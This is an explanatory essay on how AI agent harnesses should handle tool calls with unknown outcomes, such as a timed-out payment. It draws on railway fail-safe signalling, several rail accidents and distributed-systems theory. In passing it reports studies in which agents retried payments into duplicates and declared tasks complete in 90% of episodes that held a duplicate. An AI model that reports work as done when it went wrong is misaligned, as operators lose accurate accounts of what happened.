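# When AI agent infrastructure should fail closed, and what that costs

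## What an agent does not know after a tool call times out

When a system lacks information it needs before acting, it can fail closed by withholding the action or fail open by letting it go ahead. The choice matters for AI agents because they now send payments, emails and software releases through other companies' services, which occasionally do not respond.

Definitions of "agent" vary. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by the maker of the Claude models, counts any AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Each request to outside software is a tool call. The model writes the name of a tool and the details of the request, and the program around the model, called the harness, runs the call and returns the result. Some tool calls only read information, such as a search through an inbox. A tool call that changes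 something in the world is called a write.

Suppose an agent that handles a company's bills receives a supplier's invoice for 4,000 euros. The amount is correct, so the agent calls a payment service to pay it. The harness waits thirty seconds, then returns a timeout error to the model. No reply comes later. The error means only that no answer arrived while the harness was waiting, so the agent can't tell from it whether the supplier was paid.

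### What may have happened to the payment

A timeout can have several causes. The request may have been lost on the way, or the service may have crashed before acting on it, in which case the supplier has not been paid. The service may have made the payment, but its reply was lost (a lost acknowledgement). The request may still be waiting in a queue or a slow banking system, so that the payment goes through after the caller has stopped waiting (a late commit). Or the service may have done only part of the work. If the payment tool first transfers the money and then marks the invoice as paid in the company's books, a crash between the two steps means the supplier has the 4,000 euros but the books still show the debt.

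Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, built a sandbox of six simulated services, including billing, mail and deployment, and injected faults while agents worked. The agent received the same response, byte for byte, whether its request had vanished, had succeeded or was still in flight. Some requests took effect late, after 90 seconds in one version and after anywhere from 40 seconds to two hours in another. In other cases, the service completed half of a batch before the timeout. Server errors could be ambiguous too, because in some episodes the service did the work and then returned an error.

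Li also checked whether the models could tell if a timed-out write had taken effect. In pairs of episodes that differed only in this respect, the agent's first move after the timeout was the same 87% of the time, compared with 82% for two runs of the same episode. Whether the write had taken effect therefore made no visible difference to what the agents did, as one would expect if they had no access to that information.

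When a write times out, the agent faces an unknown outcome, meaning it cannot tell whether the write took effect or still will. If the write was a payment, retrying could pay twice, and giving up could leave the bill unpaid.

| What happened | What the supplier has | If the agent pays again | If the agent drops the matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | Nothing | One payment, as intended | Omission: nobody pays the supplier |
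| Lost acknowledgement | 4,000 euros | Duplicate | One payment, as intended |
| Late commit | Nothing yet, 4,000 euros later | Duplicate | One payment, as intended |
| Partly executed | 4,000 euros, but the books show a debt | Duplicate | The books stay wrong |

A decision's outcome is a poor measure of its quality, because a reckless retry sometimes happens to do no harm. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) therefore replays each of a model's decisions in every hidden history consistent with what the model had seen. In one condition, 41 replays ended cleanly, with exactly one effect and the task marked complete, but 11 of them came from retries that the evidence did not justify.

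Redelivery can also hide an outcome from the agent, although it involves no timeout. The network or a message queue delivers a single payment request twice, the service pays twice, and the caller receives an ordinary success, so nobody has a reason to check. Li's six frontier models, the strongest of the nine tested, ended up with a duplicate in 74% of these episodes. Most of the weaker models did about as badly, since the outcome didn't depend on any decision by the model. Only an idempotency key, an identifier sent with the original request, could have prevented the duplicate. The agents' own reports did little to reveal the problem. Across all causes of duplicates in Li's main experiment, the agent declared the task completed in 90% of the episodes where a duplicate occurred.

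### Did it already happen, and may it happen at all?

People use "fail closed" for two situations that call for different information. After the timeout, the agent doesn't know whether the payment already happened. In the other situation, the agent has not sent the payment yet and doesn't know whether it is allowed to, perhaps because a fraud filter has crashed or the manager who must approve payments over 1,000 euros has not replied.

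If it is unclear whether a payment is permitted, the harness fails closed by not sending it. After a payment request times out, it is unclear whether the payment went through, and the harness can't recall the request. It can then fail closed only by not sending the payment again and by holding back any step that depends on it, such as an email telling the supplier that the money is on its way.

In computer security, "failing closed" usually concerns permission. Massacci's *Is ‘deny access’ a valid ‘fail-safe default’ principle for building security* traces this meaning to a 1975 paper by Saltzer and Schroeder, which set out eight principles for designing secure systems. One of them, "fail-safe defaults", which E. Glaser had suggested in 1965, is that a system should refuse access unless someone has explicitly granted it. The argument was that this makes mistakes easier to notice. A bug in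 a mechanism that grants permission tends to shut out someone who is entitled to access, which people quickly notice, whereas a bug in a mechanism that looks for reasons to refuse tends to let in someone who should be kept out, which can go unnoticed for a long time.

Massacci objects that the principle tacitly assumes the system's purpose is to use information. If so, refusal is harmless, because a user who is denied access still has what they had before. This reasoning doesn't hold for software that controls things. In the Finnish town of Lappeenranta, heating controllers lost their internet connection during an attack and rebooted to restore it. Because the attack continued, they kept rebooting, which eventually shut the heating down. Residents had a freezing week before someone disconnected the system by hand.

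The invoice breaks the assumption in another way. Refusing access returns a user to a known state, but refusing to pay a second time leaves the company not knowing whether the supplier has been paid. That is still usually better than paying again without knowing, but a person or a later check has to find out what happened. It therefore makes sense for the harness to fail closed by holding the payment and passing it on for that check.

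### Why treating the outcome as a failure fails open

Some guidance for developers sounds cautious but can lead an agent to repeat an action that already succeeded. Wu Long's *When Your Agent's Tool Call Vanishes Mid-Stream* argues that agent systems should fail closed, which it explains as treating something as a failure when unsure whether it worked. The rule suits the case that prompted it, in which the connection broke while the model was still writing a tool call to create a file. The harness had received only part of the request and ran nothing, so another attempt could not duplicate anything.

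The same rule goes wrong for the invoice. The normal response to a failure is to try again, and Wu Long's own advice allows two attempts before the system reports an error. If the first payment went through and only the reply was lost, the second attempt pays the supplier again, for a total of 8,000 euros. By the definition, this is failing open, because the system made the second payment without knowing whether it had already paid.

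Frameworks build the same conversion into their defaults. In Pydantic AI, a Python framework for building agents, when a tool exceeds its time limit, the model receives the message "Timed out after N seconds" as a prompt to retry. But according to Pydantic's *Timeouts*, an ordinary (synchronous) Python function keeps running in its thread until it finishes. The harness can therefore prompt the model to pay again while the first payment is still going through, causing a late commit without any network fault.

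Treating an unknown outcome as a success creates the opposite problem, because nobody follows up on a payment that was never sent. A harness therefore needs "unknown" as a third status beside success and failure. A log of attempts won't settle the outcome. As Zender points out in *The Real AI Agent Failure Mode Is Uncertain Completion*, many systems record that they tried to do something, which doesn't show that it was done. (Zender is building a product for this problem, though the distinction holds regardless.) *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) likewise concludes from its experiments that an agent should not blindly retry after an ambiguous failure.

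### How common irreversible actions are

How much harm a wrong guess does depends on whether anyone can undo the effect. An action is irreversible if nobody can fully undo its effect in the system where it occurs. The standard example is an email in a customer's inbox. On a strict reading, a second payment to the supplier is also irreversible. The supplier can send 4,000 euros back, but that is a compensation, a later action that repairs the effect without erasing it, and both transfers stay on the bank statement. Li's grading likewise counts a refunded double charge as a duplicate.

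Writers differ on which actions count as irreversible. Zender sorts tools into three classes: safe, side-effecting, and irreversible or high-risk. Zender puts payments, deletions and trades in the third class but email in the second, while Li classes email as irreversible.

Anthropic has estimated how often agents take irreversible actions. It drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its public API, which other companies use to build on Claude, and had Claude classify each call from its context. About 8,000 of the calls (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

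The share of irreversible actions among writes must be higher than 0.8%, because that figure counts all tool calls, including reads. Sampling single calls also gives extra weight to long jobs with many small steps, such as repeated file edits, and software engineering made up nearly half of the traffic. An agent that handles invoices and customer emails presumably takes irreversible actions far more often. The figure could also be too high, because Claude could not tell real actions from tests and simulations. The data come from one provider in late 2025 and early 2026, which is old for this field. The figure seems reasonable as a rough floor for agents in business use, but it is close to useless as a risk estimate for any particular agent.

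An operator also can't count on the model to be more careful when the stakes are higher. After an ambiguous fault, the agents in Li's tests repeated an irreversible write without checking in 9.6% of episodes and a reversible one in 6.3%. The difference is too small to show that the agents were less careful with irreversible writes, but they showed no sign of extra care.

### Where the extra attempts come from

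An ordinary program that pays invoices can also lose a reply, but with an agent, more layers can send a second request.

The lowest layer that can retry a call is the network client, the library that sends the request. AWS's *Retries*, which documents a preview version of the Python library for Amazon's cloud services, gives a default of three attempts per request. The errors that trigger a retry include read timeouts, where no response arrived. The library for Pinecone, a database service, retries after every transport failure, even for writes, and offers no way to exempt requests by type. Pinecone's *Retries and Resilience* notes that some requests to the database still get four attempts when retries are set to zero.

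The harness sits above the client. LangChain, a popular agent framework, has a component that retries failed tool calls, by default twice after the initial call. If those retries also fail, the component by default passes the error to the model so that the model can try to recover.

Many teams also run agents on a crash-recovery layer, such as Temporal, which restarts unfinished work when a machine fails. Suppose a worker process pays the invoice and crashes just before it reports back. The record shows no completed payment, so Temporal runs the step again, and Temporal's *Activity Definition* names duplicate charges as a possible result. Temporal guarantees that the system will *observe* the step as completed exactly once, but the step itself may run several times. By default, Temporal sets no limit on attempts. For steps where a second attempt would mean a double charge or a duplicate email,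 Temporal's *Fixed Count of Retries* advises a maximum of one attempt, but a developer has to know to set this limit.

The last source of repeated calls is the model, which ordinary programs do not have. After an error, it can call the payment tool again. It writes the new call from scratch, perhaps with a slightly different payment reference, so the layers below have no obvious sign that the call is a repeat.

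The attempts at each layer multiply. With three in the client and three in the harness, nine payment requests can go out before the model receives an error, and eighteen if the model then tries once more. In the worst case, where every request succeeds but every reply is lost, the supplier receives 72,000 euros. These defaults come from different products and this exact combination will be rare, but duplicate payments can occur without a bug, even when every layer works as documented.

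Often nobody is watching when the call times out, either. A clerk whose payment page freezes will probably check the bank account to see whether the payment went through. In Anthropic's sample, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones, and Anthropic treats such figures as upper bounds.

In Li's tests, the frontier models that controlled their own retries duplicated actions in only 0.5% of episodes with lost acknowledgements, because they queried the service before trying again. Li then had four models use a tool layer that repeated calls up to three times after timeouts or server errors without telling the models, as common client libraries do. Across all the faults in that test, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The tool layer had already created the duplicates by the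 time the models saw a result, so the models could not prevent them by checking first.

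## How railways stop trains when the state of the line is unknown

Railway engineers had to plan for missing information long before anyone wrote software. A signaller, the person who controls the signals for a stretch of line, can see very little of the track. A fast train can need a kilometre to stop, so its driver often can't stop in time for an obstacle that comes into view. The signaller and the driver both depend on equipment that detects whether the line ahead is empty. That equipment eventually breaks, so its designers made the signal show red when it does, which in computing terms is failing closed.

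### The track circuit and the air brake

The classic detector is the closed track circuit. Engineers divide the line into sections and insulate the rails of each section from those of the next. A battery at one end of a section sends a weak current along one rail, through the coil of a relay (an electrically operated switch) at the other end, and back along the other rail. The current turns the coil into a magnet, which holds up the relay's arm. The raised arm closes a second circuit, and the signal at the entrance to the section can show green only while that circuit is closed.

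When a train enters, its wheels and axles connect the two rails. Most of the current takes this shortcut, so the coil releases the arm, which drops under its own weight, and the signal turns red. A dead battery or a snapped wire has the same effect. A broken rail usually does too, because it interrupts the current. A signaller who sees the section marked "occupied" can't tell which of these has happened, but red is the right signal for all of them until somebody has checked.

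The design is safe because the signal shows green only while current flows. An engineer could instead have wired the circuit so that a train completes it and turns the signal red. That would work just as well when nothing was broken, but a dead battery would leave the signal green while a train stood in the section.

The automatic air brake applies the same idea on board. A pipe full of compressed air runs the length of the train, and each carriage has its own air tank and valve. Pressure in the pipe keeps the brakes off. If the pressure falls, each valve lets air from the tank push the brakes on. The driver can lower the pressure to brake, but it also falls if the train breaks in two and the pipe tears, so both halves stop. Air leaks from the tanks of a parked train and the brakes eventually release, so the crew has to apply hand brakes as well.

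Engineers call a fault a right-side failure if it leaves the system in the safe state and a wrong-side failure if it doesn't. A dead battery in a closed track circuit is a right-side failure. A relay arm that sticks in the raised position is a wrong-side failure, because the signal can then show green whether or not a train is there. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010) defines the fail-safe principle as a requirement that no component failure can put the system in an unsafe state. Real equipment only approximates this, as that accident showed.

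### The axle counter after a restart

A track circuit needs no memory. When power returns after a cut, the relay rises if the section is empty and stays down if it isn't. Many railways instead use axle counters, which do rely on memory. Sensors at the ends of a section register each passing axle and its direction. Network Rail's *General Information on the Siemens Axle Counter Systems* (2018), which covers equipment on Britain's main lines, explains that a computer then compares the number of axles that entered with the number that left. If the two numbers match, the section is clear.

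If the computer loses power for a minute, a train may enter the section during the outage, or one may already be standing there. After the restart, the sensors can't show whether the section is occupied, because they react only to passing wheels. The counter therefore restarts with the section marked "occupied", since a count of zero would show it as clear without any evidence. The section stays marked "occupied" until people have carried out a reset procedure.

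This is the closest railway match to an agent's problem after a timeout. Like an axle counter, the harness works from a record of events, such as "payment sent, no reply", and doesn't observe the supplier's bank account. If it crashes and comes back with an empty list of pending payments, it is like a counter that has restarted at zero. To do what the axle counter does, the harness would have to treat every payment sent without a recorded result as having an unknown outcome.

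Resetting the counter is dangerous because the equipment will then show the line as clear even if a train is standing in the section. A careless reset can therefore turn a right-side failure into a wrong-side one, so railways ask for evidence from a source other than the counter. Sydney Trains' *Axle Counter Track Section Unconditional Reset Assurance*, a form for resets during normal traffic, requires assurances from the signaller about the last rail vehicle to have entered the section. For resets while work crews have the track to themselves, Sydney Trains staff use a companion form to record who inspected the section by eye.

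The Australian Rail Track Corporation's *Resetting of Frauscher Axle Counter Systems* (2023) provides for resets by a remote signaller alone, by a signaller working with a technician on site, and with a sweep train. In a sweep, a train goes through the section after the reset, and the equipment keeps showing "occupied" until as many axles have left as entered. This method doesn't rely entirely on whoever pressed the reset button. If that person was wrong and a train is still in the section, the driver of the sweep train, who has to proceed with caution, should be moving slowly when they find it.

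Network Rail's *Axle Counter System* (2009), a standard for new installations, requires the equipment to enforce certain procedural steps rather than relying entirely on staff discipline.

A backup computer that takes over from a failed one raises the same problem as a restart. After an incident during tests of new metro signalling in Hong Kong, the government's engineering department, EMSD, described a third controller on standby that received only part of the primary controller's data, so the two were not synchronised. The system would switch to this standby automatically if the first two controllers had problems. It could then start directing trains with incomplete data about the line, whereas an axle counter that has lost its count holds trains back.

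### Wenzhou and Fort Totten: an occupied line that showed as clear

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another near Wenzhou in eastern China, and 40 people died. According to Railway Gazette, the official investigation found that a fuse had failed in an LKD2-T1 signalling unit, which appears to have disabled the track circuit detection. A signal then showed a false green. A station technician had noticed three other malfunctioning signals nearby but missed this one.

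Losing the detection should have turned the signal red. A widely repeated explanation for the green is that the unit kept using its last reading from before the fuse failed, when the line was still empty. This would fit the facts, but Railway Gazette doesn't confirm it and notes that the official report lacks some technical details. Either way, it was a wrong-side failure. If the explanation is right, the fault lay in a computer that treated an old "clear" as current. An agent can make the same mistake when it queries a service whose records are out of date.

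Staff may struggle to catch such a fault. *A real time train safety and collision prevention system* (2017) criticises train control design for lacking inherent fail-safety and for giving controllers very little information when data acquisition fails.

The collision near Fort Totten station in Washington, D.C., on 22 June 2009 is better documented. A metro train hit a stationary one from behind, killing nine people, including the moving train's driver. Ambulances took 52 people to hospital. The metro's track circuits used an audio signal instead of a steady battery current, but they worked in the usual way. A transmitter sent the signal into the rails at one end of the section and a receiver picked it up at the other. If the signal was strong enough, it raised the relay, which indicated that the track was empty.

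Five days earlier, a crew had finished replacing one of the devices that connect this circuit to the rails. The new part came from a different manufacturer, and technicians had to raise the transmitter's power from 30% to 55% before the relay would reliably rise. The transmitter was producing an unwanted oscillation that reached the receiver through the metal racks holding both modules. At the higher power, this oscillation was strong enough to act as the real signal and keep the relay up even when a train was short-circuiting the rails. When NTSB investigators examined the relay after the crash, it still indicated an empty track, although both wrecked trains were on it.

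The circuit had missed almost every train for those five days without a collision. The system sent speed commands only to trains it had detected, and a train that received no command had to stop, a default that was meant to be safe. Earlier trains had avoided a collision partly because those entering the faulty section at normal speed had enough momentum to roll into the next section, where the equipment detected them again. On the day of the accident, the driver of the first train was running slowly behind another train and entered at about 25 mph, although the system allowed 45. When the commands disappeared, the train stopped entirely inside the 738-foot section. The train behind had also stopped, but 39 seconds after its stop command it received a new command to go at 55 mph. Its driver applied the emergency brake, but a curve and a fence had hidden the stationary train until it was too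 late.

The first train failed closed, and this put it in danger because the system controlling the second train had no record of the first train's position. Stopping is safe on a railway only if other trains stop too. The speed calculation ignored past occupancy, so it left out a train that had entered a section and never come out. An axle counter would have continued to report that section as occupied. The advantage of a track circuit is that it tests the rails continuously and doesn't depend on a complete history. A harness would ideally have both kinds of evidence: a lasting record of the payments it has sent, and a way to query the service about them.

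The control centre's software did produce alarms about the faulty circuit, but it cleared them automatically. Each week, it generated about 5,000 alarms across the network for circuits that showed "occupied" without a train and about 3,000 for circuits that showed "vacant" when they apparently shouldn't have, which together made one alarm every 75 seconds. To reduce the clutter, the software acknowledged and deleted minor alarms if nobody responded within 60 seconds. If it detected no sign of a train for 30 seconds, it removed the train from the display without any alarm. It deleted more than 1,000 of these "ghost trains" a week. The NTSB concluded that the alarm volume would have thoroughly desensitised the controllers and that nobody could have expected them to foresee the collision.

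Two near-collisions at another metro station in 2005 had already exposed the same kind of fault, and engineers had devised a better test for it. But none of the technicians investigators interviewed in 2009 knew about the test.

### Bad Aibling: an override of equipment that worked

On 9 February 2016, two regional trains collided head-on on a single-track line at Bad Aibling in Bavaria, even though the signalling logic had not failed. The collision killed 11 people, seriously injured 27 and slightly injured 63, according to BEU's *Zugkollision, 09.02.2016, Bad Aibling* (2018), the report of Germany's rail accident investigators. One of the seriously injured died two months later.

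The trains should have passed each other at Kolbermoor, the next station. The signaller at Bad Aibling, who controlled both stations, had cleared the westbound train to leave Kolbermoor too early and then apparently forgotten about it. Because of that clearance, the interlocking, the equipment that prevents conflicting routes, blocked departures in the opposite direction. When the signaller tried to clear the eastbound train out of Bad Aibling, the signal stayed red. The control panel didn't directly display the reason, and the signaller concluded that the equipment was faulty.

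For such faults, German signals have an override called Zs 1, a substitute signal that lets a train pass a red signal. The signaller used it at 06:43 to let the eastbound train leave and again at 06:45 at the next signal. The westbound train left Kolbermoor on schedule at 06:45, with a normal green signal. The signaller noticed the mistake and made an emergency radio call at 06:46:20, but chose the function that reached track workers and neighbouring signallers instead of the one that reached drivers. The trains collided 42 seconds later. The investigators calculated that a call to the drivers could have prevented the crash.

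The signaller had been playing an online game on a phone, but the investigators could not determine whether the signaller would have forgotten the westbound train without the game. They also found several problems with the workplace. On the neighbouring stretch of line, the whole track lit up yellow on the panel once a train had permission to enter it, but on this stretch it stayed dark. A rule from 1984 called for direction indicators on lines like this one, but only as funds allowed, and nobody had installed them here. The rulebook had detailed instructions for handling faults but left out the first step, finding out whether there was a fault.

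That omission is the part most relevant to agents. When a safety system blocks an action, the equipment may be broken or may have detected a real conflict, and the two can look the same from outside. The signaller did check the track sections before using the override, but the rules did not allow that check in this situation, and the display for one of the two sections was incomplete. The westbound train was also still standing in Kolbermoor station, so the track was empty even though that train already had permission to enter it. Similarly, an agent that queries a payment service while its first request is still in a queue would find no payment yet, although one is on the way.

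### Delay, and the risk of moving trains by hand

A right-side failure hurts nobody directly, but it stops traffic. The signal stays red over an empty track, and following trains wait too, until somebody confirms the track is empty. How long that takes depends largely on how far away that person is. Washington's 5,000 weekly alarms for falsely occupied circuits suggest how common these faults can be, although about 100 of the roughly 3,000 circuits caused most of them and many cleared by themselves. At Bad Aibling, a small signal box for three stations, signallers had used the substitute signal ten times in the three months before the accident, or about once every nine days, not counting the train that crashed. The BEU found a plausible explanation for each use, so the override had not become a bad habit there.

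Delay is also why such overrides exist. According to the BEU, the German railway administration agreed in 1948 to put substitute signals at most station exits and along open lines to speed up operations. An operator who wants a system that always fails closed can expect the same pressure to add overrides.

When train detection fails, railways switch to manual working, in which people keep the trains apart. Under Australian rules published by RailSafe, if a track circuit may have stopped detecting trains, signallers must set the signals leading into the section to stop, block the controls so that nobody clears them by accident, and inform maintenance staff and the network controller. They then let trains through by block working, in which staff admit a train only after establishing that the previous one has left. Signallers may not use the affected equipment again until a maintenance representative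 has tested and certified it.

Manual working removes the equipment's protection, and people have to replace it with a procedure, which they sometimes omit. *重大インシデント調査事例*, a digest of serious incidents from the Japan Transport Safety Board (JTSB), describes a subway train whose automatic control applied the brakes just after it left a station in March 2010. The control centre told the driver to switch off the automatic control and carry on, but nobody introduced the substitute block system that should have replaced it. The train continued until it entered a route where another train was standing. The driver braked hard and stopped about 60 metres short.

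The risk an override adds depends on which protections stay in force while it is used. In Washington, a manually driven train without speed commands could proceed with the control centre's permission, but the equipment still held it to 14 mph, a speed at which a driver has a fair chance of stopping for whatever is ahead. The German substitute signal imposed no comparable limit. The BEU noted that only Germany and Austria let signallers use such a signal without additional restrictions, such as an order to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the driver can see, and called this a potential risk in principle. The rules did require such an order for the eastbound train at Bad Aibling, but the signaller didn't give it and the equipment didn't enforce the requirement. The investigators suggested several remedies, including a technical lock that would disable the substitute signal whenever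 a train had clearance to come the other way.

These investigations don't measure the added risk. Each examines a single event, so it can show how manual authority fails but not how often. A fair comparison would also have to count the trains that staff moved safely past failed signals, which seldom appear in accident reports. Still, the pattern is consistent enough to guide design. The danger comes when someone decides to move a train that the equipment has stopped.

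### What an agent's harness can and cannot copy

The most directly applicable lesson is to require positive evidence before proceeding. A signal shows green only when current flows through the rails, so a dead battery turns it red. Similarly, when a payment request times out, the harness should treat the missing reply as a reason to stop, and send a second payment only once it has evidence that the first did not and will not happen.

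The evidence must also come from the system whose state is unknown. At Fort Totten, the false signal reached the receiver through an equipment rack, so it carried no information about the rails. A harness's log of its own attempts likewise carries no information about what happened at the bank. Bad Aibling suggests that a person who has to release a payment held by the harness should see the earlier attempt that caused the hold, instead of a bare error that looks like a malfunction.

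*The Execution Gap in Safety-Critical Systems*, an unsigned essay, draws a different lesson from railways, which is that permission should be checked at the moment of action. It points out that an interlocking checks the route just before the signal clears, however long ago someone approved the journey, whereas an AI agent may act on a permission that was valid only when someone granted it. This is sound advice, but checking permission doesn't establish whether a payment has already gone through. On a railway, one check of the track can settle both questions, because a train that has already entered is also the reason not to admit another. A payment service, however, may well approve a second transfer to a supplier who has just received the first.

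The comparison has a more basic weakness. A signaller can hold a train until it passes the signal, and the driver can brake even after that, but the harness cannot stop a payment request it has already sent. Stopping may also leave things in an unsafe condition. A train that halts between stations is usually safe as long as the signals behind it work, while a software release that halts halfway can leave customers on two incompatible versions.

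Railways also own their detectors, and if staff distrust them, someone can walk along the line and look. An agent usually depends on another company's service for information about what happened, and if that service offers no way to look up a payment, the harness can't add one. The company running the agent can sometimes check a separate source, such as its own bank statement, but that may not arrive until the next day.

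A railway's control centre can also stop other trains. After the Fort Totten collision, the control centre held them at stations and cut the power to the neighbouring track. This works only if the message reaches the right people, as the emergency call at Bad Aibling showed. For the invoice, there may be no one with that kind of authority. The harness controls its own calls, but it can't stop a colleague from paying the same invoice by hand, or another agent from paying it through a different account. A shared record of held payments would help within one company, but it wouldn't bind the payment service or the bank.

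Railways also face a much easier trade-off. Wrongly assuming that a section is occupied delays a train, while wrongly assuming that it is clear may kill people, so every signal on the network can have the same default. For an agent, the trade-off depends on the action, since a second reminder email is a nuisance but a missed payroll run is a serious omission. A wrongly held train is also hard to overlook because the driver is on the radio and passengers complain, whereas a wrongly held payment goes unnoticed until the supplier sends a reminder. A harness that holds actions when the state is unknown therefore has to pass each hold to a person or to a later check with a deadline.

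The last difference is that railway staff can close the entrance to a section before they inspect it, as the Australian rules require. No train can then enter, so a track found empty stays empty, and staff can safely reset the axle counter. After a timeout, the harness can't take an equivalent step, because it has already sent the request. It may query the payment service at 10:00, correctly find no payment, and pay again, only for the original request to leave its queue at 10:30 and cause a second payment.

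## Why a caller cannot guarantee that an action happens exactly once

Computer scientists showed in the 1970s that sending more messages after a missing reply never makes both sides certain. This holds even if the payment service confirms each payment, the harness confirms that the confirmation arrived, and the service confirms that too. Later work established what a caller can still achieve and how much of it depends on the service.

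### The Two Generals

Akkoyunlu, Ekanadham and Huber published the argument in 1975 as a story about two groups of gangsters. Gray (1978) replaced the gangsters with generals in *Notes on data base operating systems*, and the problem is still called the Two Generals Problem.

Two armies camped on separate mountains will win if they attack at the same time, but an army that attacks alone will lose. The generals can communicate only through messengers, whom the enemy may capture. In the version that Dahlin uses in a university course on computer systems, one general proposes 11 am and the other agrees. The first general writes back to confirm, since the second can't safely attack without knowing that the agreement arrived. The second general acknowledges the confirmation but doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived.

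To prove that no rules can solve the problem, suppose the generals have rules that always make them act alike and that sometimes lead them to attack. Among the cases where both attack, take one with the fewest delivered messages. Say the last message to arrive went from General A to General B. Now let the enemy capture that messenger and every later one. General A receives the same messages as before, so A still attacks. Because the rules make the generals act alike, B must attack too. Both have then attacked with one fewer delivered message than the minimum, which is a contradiction.

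The only exception is a minimum of zero messages, where both generals attack although none has arrived. B then attacks whenever no messenger comes, even if A never wanted to attack that day. The messages therefore make no difference, and the generals must have decided in advance.

The invoice can pose the same problem. Suppose the company closes its books at five o'clock and wants them to show the invoice as paid if and only if the service has paid it by then. Whichever side sends the last message has to act without knowing whether it arrived, and another confirmation only moves the uncertainty to the other side. As Dahlin points out, this is true even when every message gets through, because neither side can rely on that in advance.

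The Two Generals argument rules out certainty on both sides by a deadline, such as the thirty-second timeout that the harness sets for itself. It does not prove that exactly-once payment is impossible, though people sometimes cite it as proof. The generals have to act together at a fixed time, whereas a company can usually accept that the supplier gets paid once, sooner or later, and that the books eventually reflect it. Dahlin likewise moves on from the paradox to an easier goal, delivering a message at least once.

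### At most once or at least once

A tool call descends from the remote procedure call, which lets a program run a procedure on another computer much as if it were local. Its designers had to decide what to guarantee when messages got lost. Under at-most-once semantics, the procedure never runs twice but might not run at all. With at-least-once semantics, the system repeats the request until a reply arrives, so the procedure may run several times.

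Spector (1982), in *Performing Remote Operations Efficiently on a Local Computer Network*, worked out how often the remote operation runs under four kinds of promise:

| Promise | If only messages get lost | If the remote computer also fails |
|---|---|---|
| Maybe | 0 or 1 times | 0 or 1 times |
| At least once | 1 or more times | 0 or more times |
| Only once, type 1 | Exactly once | 0 or 1 times |
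| Only once, type 2 | Exactly once | Exactly once |

If the remote computer can fail, an "at least once" operation may never happen, and a type 1 "only once" operation happens at most once. The type 2 "only once" guarantee still holds because it applies only to remote processes that keep their state in storage that survives a crash. Even then, a caller that crashes learns the result only if it can recover its own state.

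*Implementing Remote Procedure Calls* (1984) describes a system that Birrell and Nelson built at Xerox. If a call returned normally, the procedure had run exactly once. If the caller received an error instead, the procedure had run either once or not at all, and the caller couldn't tell which, just as an agent can't after a timeout.

To prevent repeats, their system gave each call an identifier made up of the calling machine, the process on that machine and a sequence number. The server kept a table with the latest number from each process and discarded any request whose number wasn't higher. This let the caller's machine resend a request as often as necessary without causing the procedure to run again.

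Birrell and Nelson also chose not to limit how long a call could take. The caller's machine sent occasional probes and kept waiting as long as the server's machine acknowledged them. An error therefore meant a crash or a breakdown in communication. A harness that gives up after thirty seconds also creates unknown outcomes when the service is merely slow. But without a time limit, a procedure stuck in a loop could leave the caller waiting forever.

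A harness that sends the payment request at most once risks leaving the invoice unpaid, while one that repeats the request until it receives a success response risks paying the invoice more than once.

At-least-once calls are harmless when the operation is idempotent, meaning that running it several times has the same effect as running it once. Setting an invoice's status to "paid" is idempotent, unlike transferring 4,000 euros. Oracle's *ONC+ Developer's Guide*, the manual for a remote procedure call system, states that the system guarantees only at-least-once execution and that remote procedures should therefore be idempotent.

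### What a crash does to the guarantee

Messages can be lost, and either computer can also crash and forget what it was doing. *The impossibility of implementing reliable communication in the face of crashes* (Fekete, Lynch and colleagues, 1993) proves that no protocol can guarantee reliable communication if a crash wipes the computer's memory and returns it to a fixed starting state, the connection can lose messages, and there is no limit on how long a message may take. *The Data Link Layer* (Lynch, Mansour and Fekete, 1988) contains an earlier version of the proof, which applies even to connections that keep messages in order and to protocols that have to meet only very weak requirements.

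*The Fault Span of Crash Failures* (Varghese and Jayaram, 2000) sketches the proof. It starts with a normal exchange in which a sender transmits data and a receiver returns a series of replies, including the acknowledgements. The aim is to have all those replies still in transit when both computers are back in their starting states.

At first, only the first few replies are in transit. The sender crashes, restarts, receives those replies and responds as it would in the normal exchange. Its responses make the receiver, which has also crashed and restarted, send the same replies again plus one more. Repeating this adds one reply each time until the full series is in transit, and then both computers crash once more. When the sender next transmits something, the connection loses it, but the old replies arrive. The sender kept no record of the earlier exchange, so it treats them as acknowledgements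 of the new data and records that data as delivered.

A harness with no memory could make the corresponding mistake by taking a delayed "paid" from before its crash as the reply to a new payment request. Varghese and Jayaram generalised the result beyond message delivery. They showed that crashes can put any protocol that meets the same assumptions into any combination of states that its computers and connections could have reached separately.

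Dropping an assumption can make the problem solvable. The simplest solution is storage that survives a crash, and Lynch and colleagues cite link protocols by Baratz and Segall that need only one bit of it. If messages have a known maximum lifetime, a restarted computer can wait until all the old ones have expired, as computers did in the routing protocol of the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. A computer can also pick a random number after each restart and ignore replies that don't carry it, which works with high probability.

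The theorem means that a reliable harness must keep a record of what it has sent, and that record must survive a crash. Disk space is cheap, so this requirement is practical to meet. An ordinary internet connection doesn't remove it. *Reliable Messages and Connection Establishment* (Lampson, 1993) explains that reliable-message protocols, including TCP, which carries most internet traffic, deliver every message exactly once as long as nothing crashes. A crash can lose both messages and acknowledgements.

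### Why checking before paying again is not enough

Suppose neither computer crashes and the harness loses no data. The harness could query the service to check whether the payment took effect (a read-back) and pay again only if it didn't. Li proves that even this can't guarantee that the payment happens exactly once if the first request may take effect late.

Li's theorem concerns a write that is not idempotent and does not accept an idempotency key. There are two possible worlds after a timeout. In the first, the original payment request never runs. In the second, it runs at a time δ after the timeout. In both, a payment can take up to λ to appear in read-backs. The theorem covers any policy that acts only on what the harness can observe and that, in the first world, always gets the supplier paid within a time T of the timeout. If δ is greater than T + λ, the same policy always produces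 a duplicate payment in the second world.

The proof has three steps:

1. In the first world, the original request never runs, so the supplier gets paid only if the policy sends another request. It must do so by time T.
2. In the second world, every read-back up to that point gives the same answer as in the first, because the original payment hasn't happened yet. The policy therefore sends another request here too.
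3. The original request then runs at time δ, and the supplier has been paid twice.

Suppose the harness pays again if it has found no payment after five minutes. This works if the original request never runs, but it creates a duplicate payment if that request runs after twenty minutes.

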